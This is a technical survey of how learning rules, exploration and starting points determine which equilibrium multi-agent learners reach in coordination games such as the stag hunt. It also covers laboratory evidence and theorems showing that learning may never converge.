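In a symmetric two-player game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin in a single population, because both properties depend on whether the threshold is above or below one half. With more players, the risk-dominant equilibrium may not be the one with the larger basin. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* (Bukowski and Miękisz, 2018) gives an example with three players and two actions. Action 1 has a payoff of 4 if both other players also choose it, and 0 otherwise. Action 2 has a payoff of 3 if both others choose it, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

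If a share x of the population plays action 1, that action earns 4x² on average and action 2 earns 2x(1−x) + 3(1−x)². The two are equal when 3x² + 4x − 3 = 0, so the threshold is about 0.535. Action 1 therefore has the smaller basin, with 46.5% of starting points.

Yet action 1 is risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's original definition, which covers any number of players and does not reduce to a comparison against opponents who choose at random. The three positive payoffs are a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3. Kim showed that in games of this form action 1 is risk-dominant when a³ exceeds 2abc + c³, and here 64 exceeds 51. Action 1 has the larger basin only when a exceeds 2b + c. Here a is 4 and 2b + c is 5, so action 1 does not have the larger basin.

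In a large population of best-repliers with equally likely errors, 46.5% of agents must err for the population to leave action 1, and 53.5% for it to leave action 2. Stochastic stability therefore also favours action 2. Even in the theory that made risk dominance famous, the basin of attraction predicts the outcome better than the label "risk-dominant" does.

### Games where the learning rule changes almost everything

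With two actions and one population, the rule made no difference. Golman and Page show that a third action can make it decisive. Their game has a parameter N, and the entries are the payoffs to the row player:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| Plays 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game has two strict equilibria: everyone playing 1 and everyone playing 2. Action 3 is the best reply at most starting points because the other two actions can lose so much, but nobody ends up playing it.

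Suppose N is 5 and a third of the population starts on each action. Action 1 earns −1.4 on average, action 2 earns about −40 and action 3 earns 0. Under the best-response dynamics, agents leave actions 1 and 2 at the same proportional rate and move to action 3. Once the share playing action 1 falls below 1.6%, action 2 rarely meets the action it does badly against, so it becomes the best reply and the whole population moves to it. Under the replicator dynamics, the share of each action changes according to its own payoff, so action 2 nearly disappears long before the share playing action 1 has fallen much. The population is then split about equally between actions 1 and 3. Action 1 now earns about 0.4 while action 3 earns 0, so the population moves to action 1.

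As N grows, the share of starting points from which the two rules reach the same equilibrium shrinks to zero. Both equilibria remain stable under both rules throughout, so checking stability would not reveal this.

Forecasters may rarely meet such games, because the payoffs are extreme, with a penalty that grows as N³. In a less extreme three-action coordination game, which Golman and Page took from laboratory experiments, the rules lead to different equilibria from only a small fraction of starting points. Golman and Page also prove that the overlap can vanish only if the equilibrium actions are almost never the best reply at the start. Their correction to the published proof limits this condition to equilibria that resist small invasions uniformly, meaning that the size of invasion they can resist does not shrink to zero as the payoffs approach their limit.

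*Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) gives a condition that guarantees some overlap between the starting points that lead to an equilibrium under the replicator dynamics and those that lead to it under best response. The condition applies to games with an unstable equilibrium in which agents play every action with positive probability. The lines along which two actions have equal payoffs meet at that equilibrium and divide the space of starting points into sectors. If the replicator dynamics never leave the sector next to a stable pure equilibrium, both rules lead to that equilibrium from every point in the sector. Golman and Page's game has no such mixed equilibrium when N is large, so the theorem does not apply there. Castro's examples suggest that the overlap is usually large in games that have one, though the theorem guarantees only the sector itself.

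In *Individual and cultural learning in stag hunt games with multiple actions*, Golman and Page (2010) studied a variant of the stag hunt with a safe action and several cooperative ones, some of which a predatory action can undermine. The stable equilibria were the same whether agents learned from others or from their own beliefs, but a much larger share of starting points led to the efficient equilibria when agents learned from others.

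A population may also contain more than one learning rule, and the result then need not lie between the results of each rule alone. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, constructed a five-action game that shows this. Agents revise by looking at a randomly chosen member of the population. Under the first rule, they copy that member's action with a probability that rises with its payoff, which produces the replicator dynamics. Under the second, they copy the action only if it is currently the best reply. When the payoffs are extreme enough, the first rule leads from nearly every starting point to action 3, the second to action 2, and any fixed mixture of the two to action 4.

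Action 5 is disastrous in this game. Action 1 does well at first because it exploits agents who play action 5, but it loses this advantage as they abandon action 5. The outcome then depends on which other actions have survived. Agents who adopt only the best reply drop actions 3 and 4 as fast as they drop action 5, so action 2 can take over, since it does well only if almost nobody plays 3 or 4. Under the replicator rule, actions 3 and 4 spread early because they do better than action 5, and action 3 wins because it gains more from its own growth. In a population that mixes the two rules, actions 3 and 4 both survive enough to block action 2, but they grow more slowly, so action 4's early lead is enough for it to win. Even a very small share of agents using the replicator rule changes the outcome if the payoffs are extreme enough.

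### The expected quality of the outcome

A basin map also shows how well the agents can expect to do, which a list of equilibria does not. Computer scientists usually describe a game by its worst case, using the price of anarchy, which is the ratio between the best possible outcome and the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Panageas and Piliouras propose an average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin.

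In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and 3, two replicator learners who start at a random point end up at stag with probability 0.16 and at hare with probability 0.84. They eventually earn 0.16 × 4 + 0.84 × 3, or about 3.16 each, on average. The best possible payoff is 4, so the average price of anarchy is about 1.27. This is only slightly better than the worst case, a price of anarchy of 1.33, and well above the price of stability, which is 1, because most starts lead to hare.

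Other games give much better results. In one family of two-player coordination games, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to a parameter w, but the average price of anarchy never exceeds 1.21. When w is large, this means that more than four fifths of the starting points must lead to the good equilibrium. In another game, N agents each choose one of N machines and want to avoid sharing. The worst equilibrium, in which they choose at random, becomes worse relative to the best as N grows. Panageas and Piliouras prove that the replicator dynamics still reach an optimal outcome from all but a negligible set of starting points, because the random equilibrium is unstable.

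When outcomes are averaged over basins, learning does well in games where the bad equilibria are unstable or have small basins, but less well in the stag hunt, where the bad equilibrium is also the safe one. Researchers make similar calculations for strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and one aim of opponent shaping is to enlarge the basin of the better equilibrium.

### Exploration can erase the start

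The basins above are for agents whose exploration rate is zero or fixed, but trainers often vary it. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) show in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that temporarily raising the rate can permanently change the outcome. They study Q-learners that choose actions by softmax, and use catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how a small change in a parameter can make a stable state disappear.

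Suppose two such learners play the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and 3. Both have settled at stag with an exploration rate T close to zero, and a trainer slowly raises T for both. They still hunt stag 99% of the time at T = 0.2, and about 92% of the time just below the critical value of about 0.28. Just above that value, only the resting point on the hare side remains, so the agents move there and almost never hunt stag. The modest decline from 99% to 92% would have given an observer little warning of this shift. If the trainer then lowers T back to zero, the agents stay at hare.

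A proof by Leonardos and Piliouras explains why the change is permanent. In a symmetric two-action game with a threshold above one half, there is no resting point at any exploration rate where both agents play the risky action, stag, with a probability between one half and the threshold. The resting points on the hare side therefore never connect with those on the stag side. At very high exploration, the only resting point is slightly below one half, and it moves down to hare as exploration falls. Heavy exploration by one of the two agents is enough to cause the change.

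Exploration can erase the effect of the starting point. If agents in the stag hunt begin with high exploration and reduce it slowly enough for learning to keep up, as is common, they forget their initial estimates and end up hunting hare in every run. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a potential game with random payoffs and ten actions per player, starting learners near each of the 100 pairs of actions. After one cycle of rising and falling exploration, they all reached the same outcome. It was the best one in that game, but this isn't guaranteed. For any number M, there are games in which a period of exploration multiplies the agents' eventual payoffs by at least M, and others in which it divides them by at least M.

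Exploration does not always favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different equilibrium. The two sets of resting points connect in this game, and the outcome depends on when and how strongly each agent explores. A forecaster therefore needs the whole exploration schedule, because its final value is a poor guide to the outcome.

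### What people did in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested whether groups would diverge at the basin boundary that fictitious play predicts. In each of fifteen rounds, each member of a seven-person group chose a number from 1 to 14. A person's payment depended on that number and on the group's median, which everyone learned after the round. The game has two symmetric equilibria, one in which everyone chooses 3 and earns 60 cents a round, and one in which everyone chooses 12 and earns $1.12.

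The boundary lies between medians of 7 and 8. Successive best replies lead from a median of 7 to 5, 4 and then 3, and from a median of 8 to 10, 11 and then 12. A group whose first median is 7 should therefore eventually earn only a little more than half as much as one whose first median is 8.

Five of the ten groups had a first median of 7 or less, and all five converged almost perfectly to 3. The other five started at 8 or more and converged to 12. If the first median had no influence and each equilibrium were equally likely, all ten groups would reach the equilibrium predicted from their first median only about once in a thousand such experiments. The result is also evidence against using payoff dominance to predict where groups settle, since half of them settled on the worse equilibrium although everyone could see the payoff table.

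Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that predicting the outcome, even as a probability, requires knowing the distribution of first medians as well as knowing that people will converge. A theory of learning cannot supply that distribution, because people make their first choice before they have learned anything about the group.

The starting point did not fully determine the outcome in some earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. People chose an effort from 1 to 7, and their payment depended on their own effort and on either the lowest or the median effort in the group. Every effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and equilibria with higher effort paid more. When the lowest effort counted, for example, each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. First choices were roughly similar across the versions, but later play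 differed greatly.

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, explains the difference by people's uncertainty about one another. People adjust in slightly different ways, and this variation can push play in a particular direction until they learn what to expect. The variation then falls to zero and the group locks in on an equilibrium. When the lowest effort counts, one cautious person can lower the outcome for the whole group, but one bold person cannot raise it. When the median counts, such differences largely cancel out, and groups of nine tended to keep the median of their first round. In Crawford's estimates, this model fits better than either a deterministic rule or the permanent errors of stochastic stability. A forecast for such groups therefore has to account for random variation in the early rounds as well as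 the first choices.

People can also carry a starting point over from other games. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar but not identical stag hunts. When a convention emerged, it was the payoff-dominant one, stag, as in an earlier experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. A forecaster who treated each game as new and drew its starting point at random would have expected many of these groups to settle on hare.

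## The case that the learning rule can be chosen to reach the better equilibrium

Two softmax policy gradient learners reach stag from about 20% of random starts and two best-response learners from 8%, so the choice of learning rule affects the outcome. Some researchers treat equilibrium selection as a design problem. They think the equilibrium that agents reach depends on the rule as much as on the game, so a designer who prefers the payoff-dominant equilibrium can look for a rule that leads there. This is plausible because, by Bergin and Lipman's theorem, suitable error rates can select any strict equilibrium, but the theorem does not supply a usable rule.

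The proposals below change how agents copy each other, when agents are satisfied, how they value risk, or whether they anticipate each other's learning. These proposals leave the rewards unchanged, unlike methods that make agents value one another's payoffs.

### Copying whatever earned more

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed one detail of the model of Mailath, Kandori and Rob. In the older model, agents react to what each action would earn on average against the whole population. In the new one, each agent plays one game per period with a random partner, and agents then move to the action whose users earned more on average that period. As errors become rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium is risk-dominant.

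Miękisz argues in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that chance pairings can lead a population to the better equilibrium. Suppose there are 100 hare hunters, and a player earns 3 for hunting hare, 4 for hunting stag with another stag hunter, and 0 for hunting stag with a hare hunter. If two of them hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 3, so the whole population copies them. Two errors are therefore enough to move the population from hare to stag. Moving it back takes at least 21 errors, because the stag hunters' average falls below 3 only if more than a quarter of them meet a hare hunter.

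If the error rate is 0.01 and everyone revises at once, the population takes about 530 periods on average to leave hare and more than 10²¹ to leave stag. In the best-reply model with the same error rate, leaving stag took 3×10²⁸ periods. Robson and Vega-Redondo accordingly describe convergence in their model as relatively fast.

Very small groups are an exception. Among four hunters, a single hare hunter reduces the stag hunters' average payoff to 8/3, so one error is enough to move the group away from stag, while it still takes two to move it away from hare. Miękisz shows that this exception can apply to groups of any size if the two equilibria have nearly equal payoffs. If the payoff from a shared stag were 3.01, the exception would apply to every group of up to 300.

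Miękisz's main result is that the prediction can reverse in large populations. If agents revise one at a time and the error rate stays fixed at some low value, nearly everyone hunts hare nearly all the time once the population is large enough. The same holds if each agent has a small independent chance of revising in each period.

The two results differ in which limit they take first. If errors become rarer while the population keeps its size, a lucky pairing becomes far more likely than an extra error, so agents settle on the equilibrium that takes only two errors to reach. If the population grows while the error rate stays fixed, the share of stag hunters who meet a hare hunter gets close to its expected value. Comparing what the two actions earned then amounts to comparing their expected payoffs, which brings back the 3/4 threshold. Letting agents play many rounds between revisions has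 the same effect.

Miękisz finds no reversal when everyone revises at once and errors are rare enough, but population size still affects speed. With 1,000 agents and an error rate of 0.01, the wait to leave hare rises from 530 periods to about 350,000. About ten agents err in a typical period, and those who meet hare hunters earn nothing, which lowers the average payoff for stag.

This is a serious restriction for trained agents, because a training algorithm that averages over a large batch of games before each update removes the randomness that the efficient result depends on.

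### Content and discontent agents

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a learning rule for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. One intended use was a wind farm, where each turbine's setting changes the wind that reaches the others in ways engineers do not fully understand. The rule is meant to maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs, which on a wind farm is the total power produced.

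Each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and it is either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ε is a small number, and c is a constant larger than the number of agents. In each period:

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action with probability 1 − εᶜ and otherwise tries another action at random. A discontent agent picks any action with equal probability.
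2. If a content agent repeated its benchmark action and got its benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
3. In every other case, the action it just took and the payoff u it just got become its new benchmarks. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

An agent is thus much more likely to settle for a high payoff than a low one. It also becomes restless if its payoff changes for any reason, even for the better. One experiment can therefore make every agent restless, because it changes other agents' payoffs, their random choices then change more payoffs, and so on.

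Marden and colleagues prove that the stochastically stable states are those in which all agents are content with a combination of actions that has the highest total payoff. In terms of resistance trees, leaving any settled state for general discontent has the same resistance, c, because a single experiment is enough. Stag therefore loses the disadvantage it has under other rules, where it is easier to leave than hare. The settled states differ in how readily discontent agents accept them. The resistance to n agents accepting a combination with total payoff W in the same period is n − W, which is lowest where W is highest.

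In the stag hunt, dividing the payoffs by 5 turns the 4 for hunting stag together into 0.8 and the 3 for hunting hare into 0.6. If ε is 0.01 and both players have just hunted stag, both become content with probability 0.01^0.4, or about 16%. If both have just hunted hare, the probability is 0.01^0.8, or about 2.5%. The ratio of the first probability to the second grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

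The theorem does not cover this stag hunt, because it requires every group of agents to be affected by what the rest do, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does. If a lone hare hunter instead got 3.2, because nobody else was after the hares, a switch by either hunter would change the other's payoff. The theorem would then apply, and the rule would select stag.

The rule does not always select an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it selects mutual cooperation whenever that has the highest total payoff, even though either agent could earn more by defecting. *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) gives a related rule that selects the best equilibrium in which no agent randomises, if the game has one.

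These rules are for games that agents repeat without any change in their situation. Zhang and colleagues' framework covers games with several stages, and its actor can apply one of these rules to the critic's estimates instead of log-linear learning. A designer can then change which equilibrium the agents reach by replacing only the rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a two-stage stag hunt. Two hunters who both choose stag in both stages end with 3.75 each, and two who both choose hare get 1 each. The theory predicts that log-linear learning will reach hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the content–discontent rule will reach stag. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, starting from uniform policies, play moved towards hare under log-linear learning and towards stag under the content–discontent rule. The game, the critic and the initial policies were the same, so this is good evidence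 that the learning rule caused the difference.

This evidence comes from a very small game, however. The guarantees hold only in the limit, and Zhang and colleagues give no rates of convergence. Their critic also requires every agent's action as input and stores a value for every combination of actions, so the method loses the main attraction of the original rule. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations in every situation.

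### Attitudes to risk

Hare attracts cautious agents because it pays 3 for certain. A designer could therefore make agents less cautious. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, studied agents that value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)]

instead of at its average. When β is close to zero this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. Agents with a positive β are risk-seeking and give extra weight to good results, while agents with a negative β are risk-averse.

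For the stag hunt, the new threshold takes two lines to derive. If a share p of the population hunts stag, an agent values stag at (1/β) ln(1 + p(e^(4β) − 1)) and hare at 3. The two are equal when

p = (e^(3β) − 1) / (e^(4β) − 1).

In the general symmetric game with payoffs a, b, c and d, the threshold for action A is

(e^(βd) − e^(βb)) / (e^(βa) − e^(βc) + e^(βd) − e^(βb)).

As β approaches zero, the stag hunt's threshold returns to 3/4. The threshold is about 0.97 at β = −1 and 0.36 at β = 1, and it falls below one half once β exceeds about 0.61. Mohammadi and colleagues show that, if errors are equally likely and the population is large enough, the stochastically stable equilibrium is stag above this value of β and hare below it. Among 100 agents with β = 1, it takes 36 errors to leave hare and 65 to leave stag.

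The switch also occurs if agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff, as in log-linear learning, but at a different β (about 0.90 for this game). Risk attitude makes no difference if one equilibrium has the higher payoff and its action also has the better worst case, because agents then select that equilibrium at every β.

Changing β can affect which equilibrium agents reach well before the very long run, because it moves the boundary between the basins. Even without errors, a single population of best-repliers with β = 1 reaches stag from 64% of uniformly distributed starts instead of 25%. Risk attitude is therefore a more practical tool than rules that work only through rare errors. The drawback is that risk-seeking agents overvalue good outcomes even when their partners are unlikely to cooperate. If 40% of the population hunts stag, an agent with β = 1 also hunts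 stag and earns 1.6 on average, when hunting hare would earn it 3.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the part of this prediction about cautious agents. Two reinforcement learning agents moved around a 9×9 grid, collected resources and then met to play a stag hunt. Each got 4 if both hunted stag. An agent that hunted hare got 2 whatever the other did, and an agent that hunted stag alone got 0. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with a combined return near 20 per episode, while the less risk-averse agents settled on stag, with a combined return near 60. Risk-neutral agents also moved towards stag.

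This supports the claim that risk aversion leads agents to choose hare. It does not show that risk-seeking can overcome risk dominance, because no agents were risk-seeking and because, with these payoffs, the two actions are equally good against a partner who picks at random, so neither is risk-dominant. The agents also relied on an algorithm to compute an equilibrium, rather than finding one by independent trial and error. At each step, it estimated the payoffs and solved for an equilibrium between agents who are averse to risk and choose somewhat randomly. With enough risk aversion and randomness, there is only one such equilibrium, so the designer's settings determine the outcome in advance.

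### Shaping what the other agent learns

Unlike an independent learner, an agent that uses opponent shaping accounts for how its own behaviour changes what its partner will learn. Opponent shaping began with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. When a LOLA agent computes its gradient, it anticipates its partner's next learning step and includes the effect of its own policy on that step.

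In the stag hunt, suppose the agents hunt stag with probabilities x and y and adjust these probabilities directly. The first agent's ordinary gradient is 4y − 3. If the partner takes a learning step of size η, y changes by η(4x − 3), so raising x by a small amount raises the partner's next y by 4η times that amount. Each unit of y is worth 4x to the first agent. Multiplying the two effects gives an extra term of 16ηx:

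dx/dt = 4y − 3 + 16ηx.

Hunting stag now teaches the partner to hunt stag, and the agent counts that as a benefit. If both agents do this with η = 0.05, the boundary between the basins moves from x + y = 1.5 to x + y = 1.25, and the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from 12.5% to 28%. The extra term is zero when x is zero, since an agent that never hunts stag gains nothing from a partner who does. All-hare therefore stays stable however large η is, so shaping helps agents that start near the boundary but cannot move a pair that has already settled on hare.

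Kim and colleagues extended the idea in 2021 with Meta-MAPG, which looks several learning steps ahead and adds two terms to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how that policy affects other agents' later updates. Kim and colleagues wanted agents that adapt quickly. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues asked whether the method changes which equilibrium agents reach.

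Shcherbinin and colleagues argue that the peer-learning term should be used to steer agents to the desired equilibrium. At an equilibrium where an agent's own gradient is zero, the own-learning term is also zero, but the peer-learning term need not be. If the peer-learning term points towards the desired equilibrium, it enlarges the region from which learning is sure to arrive there. It can also shift the resting point slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game. They therefore propose to "shape then cool", switching the correction off once the agents are in the desired equilibrium's basin of attraction and using ordinary policy gradient from there.

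On a grid of 441 starting points in their stag hunt, ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0% and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. Shcherbinin and colleagues then used the two terms separately, over 100 matched runs in the stag hunt and in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents face the same dilemma round after round:

| Learning rule | Runs ending at stag | Runs ending in cooperation in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma |
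|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Meta-MAPG (both terms) | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference on its own, and the peer-learning term produced almost the whole gain. The 95% confidence intervals for policy gradient and Meta-MAPG overlap slightly in the stag hunt but are far apart in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the grid, 72 starting points switched to stag and none switched away from it, which makes the stag hunt result more convincing. Larger steps do not explain the gain. When Shcherbinin and colleagues scaled up the ordinary gradient to match Meta-MAPG's early updates, it reached stag from only 27.2% of starts. Stronger shaping raised the share to as much as 62.8%.

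Cooling, which switches the correction off partway through a run, had little visible effect. In 80 stag hunt runs per method, agents reached the stag equilibrium 42.5% of the time with cooling and 41.25% without it, compared with 31.25% for ordinary policy gradient.

The gains did not carry over reliably to neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each method 25 times in five environments. The methods performed about equally in four of them, and in one of these, a version of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, every run ended in defection. The fifth environment was a level of the cooking game Overcooked in which neither cook can make soup alone. Peer-learning had the highest average score there, 4.77 against 3.10 for the ordinary learner, but nearly all of it came from one run that scored 117. The median score was zero for every method. The ordinary learner succeeded more often than peer-learning,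 in four of its 25 runs. Shape-then-cool never succeeded, apparently because the agents had not reached a good basin when the correction was switched off.

Opponent shaping clearly enlarges the basin of attraction of the better equilibrium in games small enough to plot, but there is no good evidence yet that it does so in large games. The theory also requires the peer-learning term to point towards the better equilibrium. It did at nearly every starting point in the stag hunt, but a designer has no general way to ensure this.

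### Adoption, speed and the choice of goal

One objection is that these results, including Marden and colleagues' theorem, assume that all agents use the rule. A risk-seeking agent among cautious ones loses payoff. Even if all agents adopted the rule, they might not keep using it, because Binmore and Samuelson found conditions under which the learning rules that survive competition select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

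The objection has little force when one developer trains the whole population and can give every agent the same rule. It matters more when agents from different developers meet, but partial adoption can still help. If only one of the two learners in the LOLA example shapes the other, stag's basin grows from 12.5% to about 21%, roughly half the gain when both do. Some rules also protect the agents that use them. *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich) describes an algorithm that learns to cooperate with copies of itself in a social dilemma without letting selfish agents exploit it. The algorithm needs no knowledge of the game or of what the other agents did.

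Speed is a harder problem for the content–discontent rule. The constant c has to exceed the number of agents, so with ten agents and ε = 0.01, a content agent experiments less than once in 10²⁰ periods. If such a group settles on a poor outcome, it will stay there throughout any training run. Zhang and colleagues' runs show that 10,000 updates can be enough for two agents, but they are little evidence about larger groups.

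Aiming for the better equilibrium need not be slow, though. Robson and Vega-Redondo's agents need only two errors to leave the hare equilibrium, and opponent shaping and risk attitude directly change the basins of attraction. *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* (Wang and Sandholm, 2003) presents polynomial-time algorithms for repeated coordination games. The agents start without knowing the game and receive noisy payoffs, but they must observe one another's actions.

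The remaining objection is that somebody has to decide which outcome is better. This looks easy in the stag hunt, where both hunters prefer to hunt stag together, but in other games the answer depends on the criterion. A rule that maximises total payoff selects an outcome that gives 9 to one agent and nothing to the other over one that gives 4 to each. It also depends on the units, so doubling the scale of one agent's rewards can change the selected outcome. Requiring Pareto optimality, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing, avoids comparing agents' payoffs but doesn't settle the choice in the Battle of the Sexes, where both equilibria are Pareto optimal.

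Even in the stag hunt, a designer might reasonably prefer hare. After training pairs of agents, Gonzales and colleagues made one partner take a fixed action some of the time. Pairs that had learned stag lost much of their return, while pairs that had learned hare kept most of theirs. Stag is the better equilibrium for agents with dependable partners, but hare may be better for agents that will work with strangers. Shcherbinin and colleagues acknowledge that payoff, fairness and robustness can conflict and that their method takes the goal as given. The best reply is that designers who ignore the question still make a choice, because any learning rule they use will favour some outcomes over others.

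## The case that learning may reach no equilibrium at all

In many games, learning agents never reach an equilibrium, and their behaviour keeps changing for as long as they learn. Game theorists traditionally saw this as a fault in the learning rules, but in 2019 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras argued that the fault lies in the concept of Nash equilibrium. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) explains the resulting view, in which the meaning of a game is a function that turns a distribution over starting points into a distribution over the attractors of learning. If an attractor is a cycle or a chaotic set, that cycle or set is the outcome.

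### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and that shares r, p and s of a large population play rock, paper and scissors. Rock then earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. The population's average payoff is zero, so the replicator dynamics are

dr/dt = r(s−p), dp/dt = p(r−s) and ds/dt = s(p−r).

Each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff, and the three payoffs sum to zero, so the product of the shares, r·p·s, never changes. The product is highest, at 1/27, when the three shares are equal, and this is the game's only equilibrium. A population that starts anywhere else has a lower product, so it never reaches the equilibrium. If all three actions are present, it travels round the equilibrium on a closed curve. For example, if half the population starts with rock and a quarter with each of the others, the product is 1/32. Each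 action's share then swings between 19% and 50%. Paper peaks after rock, and scissors after paper.

Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, express the conserved quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the population from the equilibrium, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They also study zero-sum games with more actions, where orbits need not close. If such a game has an equilibrium that uses every action, the replicator dynamics show Poincaré recurrence, which means that from almost every starting point, the path returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Otherwise, the actions that appear in no equilibrium die out.

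When each agent's state is described by its accumulated payoffs, a cloud of starting points changes shape as the agents learn but keeps its volume. The conserved divergence also confines the cloud to a bounded region. Recurrence follows because the cloud keeps moving within that region without shrinking, so it must eventually overlap its earlier positions. The recurrence theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

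Play in rock-paper-scissors follows closed curves only when learning steps are infinitely small and agents don't explore. With a finite step, multiplicative weights divides the product of the three shares, r·p·s, by Z³ each round, where Z is the number each share is divided by to make them sum to one. Away from equilibrium Z is greater than 1, so the product shrinks and play spirals outwards until nearly everyone is playing the same action at any given moment. In the continuous Q-learning equation, the exploration term pulls play towards randomness and raises the product everywhere except at equal shares, so play spirals inwards and settles. Whether a trained population cycles in this game therefore depends on its step size and exploration rate as well as on the payoffs.

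### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge in a game with only three actions per player. In the version below, the row player's payoff comes first. The row player does best by matching the column player's number, and the column player does best by choosing the number after the row player's, with 1 following 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
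| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

From (1, 1), the column player gains by switching to 2. The row player then gains by switching to 2, the column player moves on to 3, and so on through six pairs of actions and back to (1, 1). In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, but this equilibrium is unstable, and play near it spirals out towards the six-pair cycle.

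Under fictitious play the cycle also slows down. Each player responds to the whole record of past play, so as the record grows, it takes more rounds to change a player's best response. With these payoffs, each stay at a pair eventually lasts about 2.5 times as long as the previous one. By the time the players leave a pair, that stay accounts for about 60% of all the rounds played so far.

The players earn more in total on the cycle, where every pair of strategies gives them 3, than at the equilibrium, where it gives them 2. In other games the gap can be arbitrarily large. Biggar and Papadimitriou recount a result by Kleinberg and colleagues about a family of three-player games in which the replicator dynamics also approach a six-step cycle, and payoffs on that cycle can exceed the equilibrium payoffs by any factor.

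### The impossibility theorems

A better learning rule may not prevent such cycles. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. Uncoupled rules are a large class in which each agent's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other agents' payoffs.

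One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three agents in a circle each choose between two actions, and each wants its action to differ from the next agent's. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability one half. A small change to the third agent's payoffs changes the first agent's equilibrium probability, say to 0.51, and leaves the other two at one half. The first agent does not know the third agent's payoffs, so it cannot tell which of these games it is in. A learning rule that stops at the equilibrium of every such game must therefore leave the first agent's probability unchanged whenever the other two are at one half, whatever that probability is.

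The same argument applies to the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own deviation near the equilibrium. The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to current strategies. It also requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die away exponentially. Independent learners are uncoupled, but a LOLA agent is not, because it uses its partner's payoffs to anticipate the partner's next step. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules converge in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum and potential games. Others converge in general to correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate through a shared signal. *Stochastic uncoupled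 dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) considers uncoupled rules with random choices, which can reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules. It covers any continuous rule that is deterministic and has no memory, in discrete as well as continuous time. Its example is a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point led to the loop, and the loop attracted all play near it, learning would in effect shrink the whole space of strategies onto the loop. This is topologically impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not. Some play must therefore cycle, settle somewhere else or move away from an equilibrium.

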